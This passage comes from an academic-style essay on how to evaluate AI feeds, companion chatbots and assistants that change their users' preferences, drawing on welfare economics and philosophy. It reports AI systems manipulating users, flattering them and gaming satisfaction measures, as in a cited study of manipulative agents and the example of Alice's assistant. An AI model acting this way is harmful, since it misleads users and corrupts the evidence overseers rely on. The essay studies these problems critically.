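Bernheim and Rangel also show that if a person has consistent preferences in each condition, and faces every set of options in each, their criterion ranks x above y exactly when all of the person's different selves, one for each condition, prefer x. If the conditions are "before using the app" and "after using the app", this is the both-standards test, apart from how it treats ties. Bernheim and Rangel add a reason for leaving some choices out.

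They would leave out a choice if the person overlooked an option, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly forecast a consequence, and they want evidence of the mistake that doesn't come from the choice itself. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right, so stepping in front of a car doesn't show that they want to be hit.

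The method becomes harder to apply when the product under review is one of the conditions in which people choose. Suppose a video app has four settings: a plain feed, a personalised feed, a personalised feed with a daily time limit, and a personalised feed with autoplay. The company is deciding whether to ship a pop-up that asks people to pick a setting while they are watching. A typical user makes these choices (the data are invented):

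| Where the user chooses | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Settings page, before using the app | limit, plain, personalised, autoplay |
| Settings page, after a month of use | limit, personalised, plain, autoplay |
| Pop-up, while watching | personalised, autoplay, limit, plain |

Four settings make six pairs. If the company keeps all the choices, it can rank only two of those pairs, with the limit above the plain feed and the personalised feed above autoplay. If it leaves out the pop-up choices, it can rank five pairs, and the limit ranks first. The company might argue instead that only people who are watching know what the feed is like. If it kept only the pop-up choices, it could rank all six pairs, and the personalised feed would rank first.

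So whether the time limit is better than the unlimited feed depends entirely on whether the pop-up choices count, which is close to what the review was supposed to find out. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same dispute. Some people trust choices made in advance because the chooser is at a distance from temptation, while others trust choices made in the moment because the chooser properly appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle the dispute.

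Other evidence can sometimes show whether users' choices are reliable. The company could ask users at the pop-up what the limit does. If many of them think it deletes their viewing history, their choices are unreliable. If they understand the limit but turn it down because they are in the middle of a video, it is less clear whether their choices are reliable. The nearest parallel is Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of addiction. They cite evidence that repeated drug use causes one of the brain's systems for forecasting reward to malfunction when people encounter cues associated with the drug, so they give more weight to commitments made away from those cues. Whether autoplay has a similar effect is an empirical question. But if the app has changed what people enjoy without making them wrong about the facts or about what they will enjoy, this criterion gives no reason to exclude their choices.

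If the pop-up counts as part of the product, because users have to live with it as well as make choices in it, the company should ask people to choose between an app with the pop-up and an app without it. But they would have to make that choice on some page, and that page would be a new ancillary condition. The company can't avoid this problem by counting every feature of the setting as part of the option. As Bernheim and Rangel note, each option would then occur in only one situation, and we could learn very little from people's choices.

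The word "never" also makes the criterion very demanding. If a user ranks two settings the same way in 95% of screen layouts, with the exceptions falling at random, the ranking has about a 36% chance of holding across 20 layouts and about a 0.6% chance across 100. A company could remove an unwelcome ranking by adding one layout that leads people to choose the other way. If an evaluator keeps the choices made in that layout, no other option offered there can rank above the one people chose.

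The paper suggests calling doubtful choices "provisionally suspect" and checking how the results change without them. The company would then at least have to report that two rankings hold with the pop-up choices included and five with them excluded.

### The fox and the grapes

A person can also be well informed about something and not want it because they can't have it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A planner who goes by preferences will see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. But the fox stopped wanting them because he couldn't reach them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the criterion at all if the process being evaluated may already have shaped them.

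If a feed stops offering films longer than ten minutes, some users will stop wanting long films and will report that the feed gives them what they want. Their reports are poor evidence that leaving out long films did them no harm.

Adaptive preferences, in Elster's sense, form when people adjust their wants to what is available without intending to. He distinguishes this from learning, and from deliberately training oneself to be content with less, as the Stoics recommended. He also says that if you want something and are free to have it or go without it, necessity can't have produced the want. So it matters whether users know they can still get long films with one tap.

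Many changes caused by AI systems don't fit this description. A companion chatbot that makes someone long for a conversation every night has created a new want rather than removed an old one, as happened to the fox. Elster treats manipulation by other people separately. A test for sour grapes alone would therefore miss much of what a persuasive product can do.

Philosophers also disagree about whether adaptation makes a preference defective. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government consciousness-raising programme reached them. She concludes that their earlier lack of complaint was a bad guide to their well-being, and prefers to judge it by what people are able to do and be.

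In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who eats after everyone else, for example, may be making the best of bad options. Khader reserves the term for preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably not have formed under better conditions. Identifying such a preference gives outsiders a reason to talk to the person about what to change, but it doesn't entitle them to overrule her.

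Others defend adaptation more generally. Donald Bruckner, in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), argues that people have good reason to act on adaptive preferences that they would endorse on reflection. Dale Dorsey, in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), denies that being adaptive affects how much a preference should count. These defenses have considerable merit. Someone who loses their sight and comes to love audiobooks has adapted to what is available, and it would be unreasonable to discount that love. Nussbaum's example is disturbing mainly because the women were malnourished, but an evaluator who discounts their preferences for that reason is relying on a view about what is good for people. On Khader's definition, a taste for short videos would rarely count as adaptive, because watching them is usually compatible with basic flourishing.

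### Judging how a preference came about

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) gives a test of autonomy that doesn't depend on what you end up wanting. You are autonomous with respect to a desire if you paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had you paid attention. The test also requires that nothing inhibited your self-reflection at the time, and that the reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

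Christman was responding to theories such as Harry Frankfurt's, where what matters is whether you want to have the desire that moves you. This second-order desire is one kind of meta-preference. But a skilled hypnotist could implant both the desire and your approval of it, so Christman looks at how both were formed.

To apply his test, a company could show users a record of how the app had changed their feed and their habits, and ask whether they would have objected. Their answers would count only if the app hadn't interfered with their ability to reflect, and the users may not be the best judges of that.

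In the essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, so a company that froze its users' tastes would also be doing something wrong. On her account, a change's legitimacy depends on how far the person directed it and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One is bored by it, but he suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he appreciates it. Another joins a cult that instils a love of jazz through coercive persuasion and drugs. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first change is legitimate. In the third case, a recommender system keeps showing someone videos about jazz until they become obsessed. She thinks this case is unclear. The person didn't set out to like jazz, and the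 company had commercial reasons for what it showed them, but they had much more control than the cult member. Ammann offers her account as a starting point, and most decisions about recommender systems will fall between the two clear cases.

The main definitions of manipulation address the influencer's part in the same process. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's "Online Manipulation" (2019) defines it as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Cass Sunstein's "Fifty Shades of Manipulation" (2016) calls an action manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

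These definitions can disagree about an openly persuasive system. Suppose a companion chatbot's first screen warns that it flatters lonely people so that they will keep subscribing. If users take in the warning, the influence is no longer hidden and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition doesn't apply. Sunstein's still might, because flattery can work on people who know about it. His definition also allows for degrees, which suits comparisons between designs, but a company that wants a yes or no has to decide what counts as sufficient. (Statutes have definitions of their own.)

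### Shaping the endorsement as well

All of these filters rely partly on what the user thinks. Brandt's drinker has to respond to the facts, Christman's subject has to look back on how a desire developed, and Ammann's jazz lover has to decide whether to carry on. A system that can shape preferences may be able to shape these judgements too. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a process in which a system's own objectives become its users' preferences through prolonged interaction. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers a system that changes its users' views about manipulation itself. A survey of these users would find no manipulation, because they have come to think it legitimate for the system to bypass their reason, influence them covertly and try to lead them into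 mistakes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people fail to notice influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a study in which people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. The groups rated the options similarly at first, but people who talked to manipulative agents then lowered their ratings of the best option and raised their ratings of harmful ones. They still rated their agents about the same as other participants rated theirs. This suggests that users' opinions of a chatbot are a poor way to detect manipulation, though it doesn't show that the agents changed anyone's idea of acceptable influence.

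In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose five "meta-preferences", which are conditions on how a system may change people. The table applies them to Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her health until she was content with a bad diet.

| Condition | What it requires | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals, identity and values are not in lasting conflict | Passes once she has stopped worrying |
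| Reflective endorsement | By her final preferences, she doesn't wish things had gone differently | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline | Fails if the limit is strict |
| Epistemic integrity | The factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | Fails if the reassurance was false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | While it is unclear what she wants, she keeps the ability to shape her future | Probably fails if her health or resolve has suffered |

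The assistant meets the conditions of coherence and endorsement by changing Alice, and removing her worries is an efficient way to do so. The limit on influence and the check on false beliefs are harder to satisfy this way, because the first compares her with how she would otherwise have been and the second compares her beliefs with the evidence about nutrition. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their list of conditions is the only correct one. They also say that the right baseline depends on the system's purpose, so a fair comparison for teaching software might be a human tutor.

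### Four ways to make endorsement more trustworthy

A company can ask people for their endorsement before they use the system, when the system can't yet have shaped their answers, though advertising and other people may have. When the company reviews a second version, it will need to ask newcomers, since existing users have already used the first.

Advance endorsement doesn't automatically have more authority. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice about which of your choices should count is one more choice. Someone who plans to eat salad but orders chips when hungry can decide the day before that the plan should count. They also make that decision at a distance from the food, so it isn't impartial evidence that decisions made at a distance are better.

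Earlier preferences can also hinder improvement. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage these patterns, even if he would have come to question them. It is therefore better to ask people about means than about ends. Charlie can't say what he will value after therapy, but he can say that he wants the chatbot not to lie to him, to tell him when it is trying to change his mind, and to let him stop.

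Another remedy is disclosure, which lets people watch for influence as it happens. Christman's test also requires it, because users can't judge a process they know nothing about. But disclosure doesn't protect people who don't read the notice, and people who understand that a chatbot is flattering them may enjoy it anyway. The company can test a notice by showing it to a randomly chosen group of users. If the notice changes neither what they believe about the system nor what they do, it shouldn't count as a safeguard.

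Time away from the system lets its influence fade. In von Weizsäcker's model of tastes, past influence fades at a steady rate. If it halves every four weeks, 84% remains after a one-week break and 12.5% after a twelve-week break. The break may therefore have to be long, and nobody will know the rate for a new product. People asked too soon may also still be missing the app.

A break from an app can give stronger evidence against a user's endorsement of it than for it. Users who no longer want the app after three months away probably wanted it because they were using it. Those who still want it may have learned what they enjoy, which would probably last through a break, or the app may have changed them permanently.

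Finally, the company can make the change reversible. This does little to make the endorsement more reliable, but it makes a mistaken approval less harmful. Withdrawing an app may not bring back its users' old preferences, though, and a cancel button gives people control in Ammann's sense only if they can still bring themselves to press it. Reversibility also isn't always desirable. Like Parfit's nobleman, someone entering a detox programme might want to be held to their decision, and ask the staff not to let them leave in the first week.

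### Requiring more evidence from more powerful systems

*Constructive Alignment* and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* both suggest that requirements should rise with a system's influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran think that simple models of preference may be adequate where influence is slight and temporary, but that persistent and personalised systems need stronger guarantees. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists what should become stricter: reflective endorsement, contestability, disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. Neither paper specifies how much evidence a given degree of influence requires. A small calculation shows why the principle makes sense.

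Suppose half the changes a system makes in its users are good for them. Judging independently, users would endorse 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. Now suppose the system persuades a share s of those who would otherwise not endorse a change, whether the change is good or bad. Users then endorse a fraction 0.9 + 0.1s of the good changes and 0.2 + 0.8s of the bad ones.

| Share won over (s) | Chance the change is good if the user endorses it | Chance the change is good if the user rejects it |
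|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 11% |

As the system becomes more persuasive, endorsements become more common and less informative. At s = 0.9, an endorsement raises the chance that the change is good only from 50% to 52%. Rejections become rarer but remain equally strong evidence, assuming that the system is equally good at winning over people with good and bad reasons to object. If it mainly won over people with good reasons, the remaining objections would be weaker evidence. Users' endorsements can therefore help justify approving a weakly persuasive system but do very little to justify approving a strongly persuasive one, while their objections can count against either.

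A company could roughly estimate s with a randomised trial. Before the trial, it asks people which changes in themselves they would reject. Suppose 20% of the control group later endorse such a change, compared with 60% of those who use the system. The system has then won over half of the 80% who would otherwise have kept rejecting it. Some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons, so this probably overstates how far the system manufactured their endorsement. But a trial lasting a few weeks will miss any influence that takes a year to build up.

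## Standards that do not rest on preferences

A reviewer might do better to judge a preference-shaping system by something other than what its users prefer, such as their health. A persuasive assistant can convince a user to endorse a bad diet, but persuasion won't lower her blood pressure.

Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, use city planning to argue for a standard that does not rest on preferences. Suppose a planner has to choose between a new district built for electric cars and one built for public transport, cycling and walking. Both would run on renewable energy, so the planner can't choose between them on carbon emissions. But people's tastes in transport depend partly on where they have lived. Mattauch and Hepburn cite research suggesting that people who move from a city with good public transport to a car-dependent one tend to own fewer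 cars, because they keep their old tastes. Residents of either district would therefore come to like the transport it offers. The planner can't ask all the future residents which tastes they would like to acquire, because some of them haven't been born.

Mattauch and Hepburn think that substantive criteria, which are concrete goals such as health or happiness, may be a better guide here. The planner would still have to predict how each district would change people's preferences, because that affects how much they walk or how often they meet their neighbours. But the planner would no longer judge the result by those preferences. Mattauch and Hepburn concede that such forecasts are difficult over decades, because the causes of happiness may change too. This is less of a problem for an app reviewed every few months.

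Another option is to judge a system by fundamental preferences, such as the wish for comfort, reliability and privacy, which may stay the same while tastes in transport change. But these preferences leave much undecided. A companion chatbot and a local choir might both serve a fundamental wish for company, and a reviewer would still need a way to tell which served it better.

### Adding up experience

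In "Back to Bentham?" (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels at the time. If u(t) is how a person feels at time t, their experienced utility over a period of length T is

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

This requires a scale with a fixed zero, so that ten minutes at +2 count for as much as twenty minutes at +1.

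People's memories are a poor measure of the total pain or pleasure in an experience, although asking people afterwards would be easier. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and three colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer trial involved the same pain plus some extra, yet 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it. They seem to have judged mostly by the worst moment and the ending. A feed that saved its best video for the end of each session might improve its ratings in the same way.

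Mood sampling relies less on memory, because researchers prompt people at random times to report how they feel at that moment. A reviewer could do this with both groups in a trial, but the prompts have to cover the whole day. Suppose a user is awake for 16 hours. Without a companion chatbot, she spends 15 of them at a mood of 5.5 and one evening hour at 6, for a total of 88.5. With the chatbot, the evening hour rises to 7, but the other 15 hours fall to 5.4 because she sees less of her friends, and the total drops to 88. Prompts sent only during the evening hour would show a one-point gain, even though her whole day got slightly worse.

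Mood sampling is especially useful when people feel a strong drive to seek an experience that gives them little pleasure. For example, someone may scroll for an hour because they can't stop, yet enjoy hardly any of it. Engagement metrics would count that hour as a success, but mood reports would probably reveal how little they enjoyed it.

A system can also improve its users' moods without improving anything else. Judged by mood, Alice's assistant would do well until her diet made her feel ill. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines a machine that gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. He thinks most people would refuse to plug in because they want more from life than experiences. If they are right, a companion that keeps a lonely person cheerful may still leave out something important. But people may refuse partly because they are attached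 to the lives they have. In "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and many said they would stay. This looks like the status-quo-favouring pattern again, so people's intuitions about the machine may depend on their circumstances at least as much as their choices between the two apps do.

### What a seven means

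People answering questions about life satisfaction judge their lives as a whole, so their answers can reflect things that matter to them but have little effect on their mood. British official surveys ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 to 10. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance uses the well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change on that scale for one person for one year. It values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a chatbot raised the life satisfaction of a million users by 0.1 points for a year, an appraiser would count 100,000 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 billion.

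The answers do carry information. Mattauch and Hepburn cite findings that people who give higher scores have more genuine smiles, seem happier to their peers and have a lower risk of suicide. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, in "The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings" (2022), used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries. The lower people's scores were, the more likely they were to later leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, and the relationship was fairly close to linear.

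However, people may change what they mean by a 7. Suppose each person has a true level of satisfaction, and reports it by placing it between the worst and best lives they can imagine for themselves:

reported score = 10 × (level − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

| | True level | Worst imaginable | Best imaginable | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| After a year of a glamorous feed | 70 | 0 | 140 | 5 |
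| After a year with an undemanding companion | 64 | 0 | 80 | 8 |

The feed's user is as satisfied as before but reports a score two points lower because they have seen so many enviable lives. The companion's user is less satisfied, but her reported score rises by one point because she has stopped imagining anything much better. An appraiser would credit the companion with one WELLBY, worth £13,000, even though her satisfaction fell by 0.6 points on her original scale.

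*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists questions from recent economic research, several of which ask people to place themselves on a ladder whose top represents the best possible life for them. A product that changes their idea of the best possible life also changes the scale they use to rate their own.

Researchers disagree about how much recalibration distorts the results. Mark Fabian considers it a serious problem in "Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis" (2022), as do Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik in "Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?" (2025). Prati and Senik use people's ratings of their own past to estimate how the meaning of the scale has shifted. Reported life satisfaction in the United States has been flat, but after their correction it rises substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. They think recalibration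 may also explain why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction during the war as before it.

The correction depends on memory, though. In an earlier paper, "Feeling Good Is Feeling Better" (2022), Prati and Senik studied more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France, and found that people tend to understate their past happiness. Happy people also exaggerate how much their lives have improved, and unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse. If someone gives their past a lower score than they gave it at the time, they may be using a different scale or misremembering. The same doubt applies to Howard and colleagues' then-test.

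Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, in "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being" (2023), avoid relying on memory by asking calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how roughly 3,350 online workers used rating scales, and correcting for these differences changed some results but not others.

A company could use the same method, for example by describing two strangers' lives and asking both groups in its trial to rate them. If people without the companion give 4 and 6, while the companion's users give 5 and 7.5, then the users' scores are 25% higher for the same lives. Dividing their 8 by 1.25 gives 6.4, which is the right answer in this example. But if one of the strangers has few friends, and the companion has led its users to care less about friendship, they will rate that life more highly because their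 values have changed, and the company would mistake this for a change in how they use the scale. Asking a neutral question, such as how dark a grey square is, avoids this mistake but detects only a general tendency to give higher or lower numbers.

Recalibration seems real enough to matter, but the link between life satisfaction scores and later decisions suggests that the scores are still meaningful. Both conclusions come from surveys in which nobody was trying to raise the scores. If a company trained its chatbot to raise them, the training would reward lowering users' expectations as readily as improving their lives.

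### Health, friendships and other goods

Amartya Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), discusses a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thinks the widows had grown used to not regarding their own health as something to complain about, so he doesn't conclude that they were healthier. A health service that assigned doctors according to complaints would have favored the men.

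Sen therefore looks at what people do and are, which he calls functionings, and at the functionings within their reach, which he calls capabilities. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the faster could choose to eat. Similarly, a reviewer would worry less about a user who chooses to spend her evenings with a chatbot than about one who no longer knows how to make friends.

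Sen leaves the choice of capabilities to public discussion. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, affiliation with others, practical reason and play, and holds that everyone should have at least a minimum of each. A shorter list might be enough for an AI companion or a recommendation feed.

| Good | A possible measure | How the measure could improve without the good |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Sleep, exercise, blood pressure | People who sleep badly stop wearing the tracker |
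| Friendships | Time with other people, friends' own reports | The chatbot drafts more messages to friends |
| Skill | A test taken without the system | Users practise only what is on the test |
| Time | Whether users keep to limits they set | Users set looser limits |
| Accurate beliefs | Questions with checkable answers | The system corrects only the beliefs tested |

A reviewer could compare these measures across the two groups in a trial. They are harder to shift than reported satisfaction, because a user's opinion of their sleep doesn't change how many hours they slept. But a company that optimises a measure will tend to improve it in ways that don't improve the good itself, so the reviewer should keep some of the measures out of the system's training.

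The list also needs weights, which may themselves depend on preferences. Suppose a study companion raises its users' skill by two points and lowers their friendships by one. Users consider a point of friendship three times as important as a point of skill before using the companion, but equally important afterwards. The net change is 2 − 3 = −1 by the earlier weights and 2 − 1 = +1 by the later ones. Mattauch and Hepburn raise this problem for the capability approach in general. If the weights come from each person's own valuations, the approach probably becomes another preference-based standard. If everyone has to use the same weights, it faces the same objections as other substantive criteria.

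Nussbaum's minimum levels don't require weights, since extra skill can't make up for having no friends at all. They are useful for rejecting a product that pushes people below a minimum, but they are little help in deciding which of two apps is better when both leave everyone above it.

### The charge of paternalism

People have legitimate goals that aren't on a reviewer's list of what is good for them, or that they rank differently than the reviewer does. A novelist may lose sleep and neglect her friends for a year to finish a book without being wrong about what is good for her. A company that withholds a product because of the list seems to be telling adults how to live.

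One reply is that the list can cover what people are able to do rather than what they actually do. The novelist can still sleep and see her friends once the book is finished. Someone whose feed has left him unable to read for ten minutes at a time has lost an ability he might later want, whatever he chooses to do now.

Mattauch and Hepburn reply that the usual charge of paternalism does not apply, because a government that refrains from influencing preferences only endorses the influences already at work. This shows that nobody can avoid having an influence, but it does not follow that a company may choose the direction by its own idea of a good life. A city council at least has to answer to its residents at elections, while a company that earns more the longer people watch has a financial interest in which idea of a good life prevails.

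If users' earlier and later preferences both favor a product, a reviewer who rejects it because it reduces sleep is overruling them. That may be justified for children, but it needs a strong reason for adults. With the two apps, however, either decision goes against one set of the users' preferences. Using sleep and friendships to decide between them is much less paternalistic, because the users have no settled view to overrule.

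Who writes the list also matters. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes public deliberation on which capacities AI models should cultivate in their users, and on how communities with different ideas of the good life can have a real part in designing the models that serve them. A list produced this way would have more authority than one written by the product team, though the minority who disagreed with it would still have grounds for complaint.

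### Keeping options open

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Robert Sugden (2004) tries to do without both coherent preferences and lists of goods. He holds that opportunity and responsibility have moral value in themselves. Roughly, his criterion is that people should be able to get whatever they may come to want and are willing to pay for. If you want tea today and coffee tomorrow for no good reason, you are better off in a town that sells both. In his model, profit-seeking traders compete for consumers with inconsistent preferences, and the resulting market satisfies the criterion.

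Sugden's ideal chooser takes responsibility for all her choices, past and future, even when they conflict. The users who approved three chatbot updates ended up with the version they started with, but they got what they wanted each time. By Sugden's standard, they have nothing to complain about unless they lost something through the changes.

A reviewer would apply the criterion by listing what users can do before and after a release. If the company adds the personalising app and keeps the plain one at the same price, users' opportunities have grown. If it replaces the plain app, each list contains something the other lacks, so comparing the lists doesn't show whether opportunities have grown. Keeping the old version available would solve this, except on a social platform where users' friends have left the old version.

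The great advantage of this measure is that a system can't change it by changing its users' tastes. If a feed drops long films, its users have lost an opportunity, even if they stop wanting long films because they can't get them.

The criterion does much less to prevent steering. Suppose a service has 100,000 videos and its feed shows each user 200 a day. The other 99.8% are still available through the search box, so the company can rank the videos however it likes without removing an opportunity. The reviewer could be stricter and count an option as open only if ordinary users can find it. For example, she might ask a random sample of users to switch to the plain feed, and not count that setting if most give up. But a feed that passed this test could still steer people very effectively.

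An experiment by Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) shows how strongly defaults can steer choices even when every option is visible. They gave 132 seriously ill patients forms for recording their wishes about care at the end of life. Some forms had comfort care already ticked and others had care aimed at prolonging life, but patients could choose either. In the group whose default was comfort care, 77% chose it, compared with 43% in the group whose default was prolonging life. When the researchers explained this and invited everyone to reconsider, only two patients changed their answers. Perhaps many of them had no firm preference for the default to override. Either way, both groups had the same opportunities, so Sugden's criterion gives no reason to prefer either form. By the same reasoning, a feed that steers attention but leaves every option open passes his test.

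Viktor Vanberg puts more weight on procedure. In "Evolving Preferences and Welfare Economics" (2014), he argues that the standard should be people's actual choices, provided they are voluntary and informed. He would let experts give people better information but not overrule them. A reviewer who followed him would check that users knew what personalisation does and were free to refuse it. This would rule out some deceptive products. But Halpern's patients chose voluntarily and kept their choices after the researchers told them about the defaults, so Vanberg's conditions wouldn't remove the effect of defaults either.

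Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, adds a condition about where preferences come from. People always influence each other's preferences, and he thinks this influence is legitimate when it has to compete. A reviewer would therefore ask how much of a person's conversation or news comes through the system. A lonely user who talks to a companion for three hours a day and to hardly anyone else is close to living under a monopoly. Several companies in the market may not help, since ten feeds that all encourage longer viewing are not really competing influences.

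Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, in "The Limits of Opportunity-Only" (2021), object that people also care about how they come to choose. Someone with thousands of options may fall back on defaults and chance cues, and later feel that the choices were not really her own. She might prefer a smaller menu that left her more in charge. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a similar criticism using self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. The paper calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient.

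This objection seems correct, but a system can also produce a feeling of being in charge, as a feed may do by anticipating its users' wishes. It would be safer for a reviewer to test what users can do. Can they explain why they are seeing a particular video, get the feed to show something they had decided on beforehand, and stop when they said they would?

### Judging an assistant as an adviser

The Munich institute IEAI (2026) notes in a research brief that most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that behaving in line with people's preferences means behaving in line with their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone but should not be the target of alignment. If a person's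 values really change, an assistant that serves "the user's preferences" has no clear instructions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a system by the standards appropriate to its role. In their view, developers already do this without saying so. The people who compare chatbot answers during training usually judge which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a simple preference score can be adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but they worry about general assistants that accompany someone through many parts of life for a long time.

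Suppose a woman asks such an assistant whether she should leave a secure job to open a bakery. A good assistant, on their account, does not presume to know her preferences, so it would ask what she wants from the change rather than infer it from her browsing. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which life is better. It could calculate that her savings would last 14 months and then leave the decision to her. It respects her values and lets them develop without manipulating them, so it would not praise her plan just to keep her talking. It also considers other people, and might point out that half the savings belong to her husband.

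A reviewer could ask trained raters to check a sample of conversations against these standards. The raters should not be regular users of the system, because regular use may have changed their idea of good advice. The sample has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If the assistant manipulates users in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one case. If it does so in 0.1% of conversations, the chance is only about 18%.

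The woman's own satisfaction doesn't count in the assessment, so the assistant can't pass by making her easier to please. It could still learn to please the raters. The standards may also change, because people who are used to flattering advisers may come to regard flattery as ordinary politeness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and favour standards that can be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories. Adding up these preferences would favour allowing it, but copyright holders might reasonably have a veto. They expect people to agree on rules of conduct more easily than on how to rank every outcome. This is plausible for advisers, since people who disagree about whether to open a bakery can agree that an adviser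 shouldn't lie about the finances.

When people can't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the ones those people would hypothetically agree to. They add that disagreement matters less when a system has little effect on anyone but its user, since each person can then have a system that follows their own goals. This works less well for systems that shape preferences, since telling an assistant to follow its user's goals doesn't settle whether to follow the earlier or the later ones. Requiring that values change only in acceptable ways doesn't settle it either, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

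Role-based standards assess an adviser's conduct, so strictly speaking they are not a welfare criterion. An adviser can follow every rule and still leave someone worse off, as when a business fails despite excellent advice. An assistant that breaks the rules by flattering a timid person may give them the confidence to succeed. These standards give a reviewer good grounds to reject an assistant that manipulates people, but passing them is weaker evidence that an assistant makes people's lives better.

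Role-based standards work best for roles that people already understand. Doctors and financial advisers have long had codes of conduct that a reviewer can adapt. *Positive Alignment* recommends that the documents governing a model state and justify the standards for its social role. The maker of a companion chatbot would first have to decide whether the chatbot is a friend, a therapist or an entertainer. A therapist should normally help clients manage without therapy, while an entertainer may properly hope that the audience comes back every night. If the company can choose the role, it will be tempted to choose the one whose standards its product already meets.

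## Formal models of AI that influences its user's preferences

Reviewers can use role-based standards to judge an adviser's conduct. The people who train the adviser need a more mechanical criterion, because a training algorithm has to score whatever the system does and then adjust the system to raise the score. Most research on how to define that score starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions.

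A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the situations the system may face (states), the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. For a video feed, the state might be what the user has watched so far, the action is the next video, and the reward is a click. The reward function never changes, so the model cannot represent a user who comes to want different videos.

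Carroll and colleagues make room for one with the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which they define as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" θ that the person might be in, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The definition is this broad because current methods of learning rewards from people can't separate the effects of these factors. For example, if a user rates actions unusually because they are hungry or misinformed, these methods will infer that the user has unusual preferences.

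The reward for an event can depend on which cognitive state's reward function is used to evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

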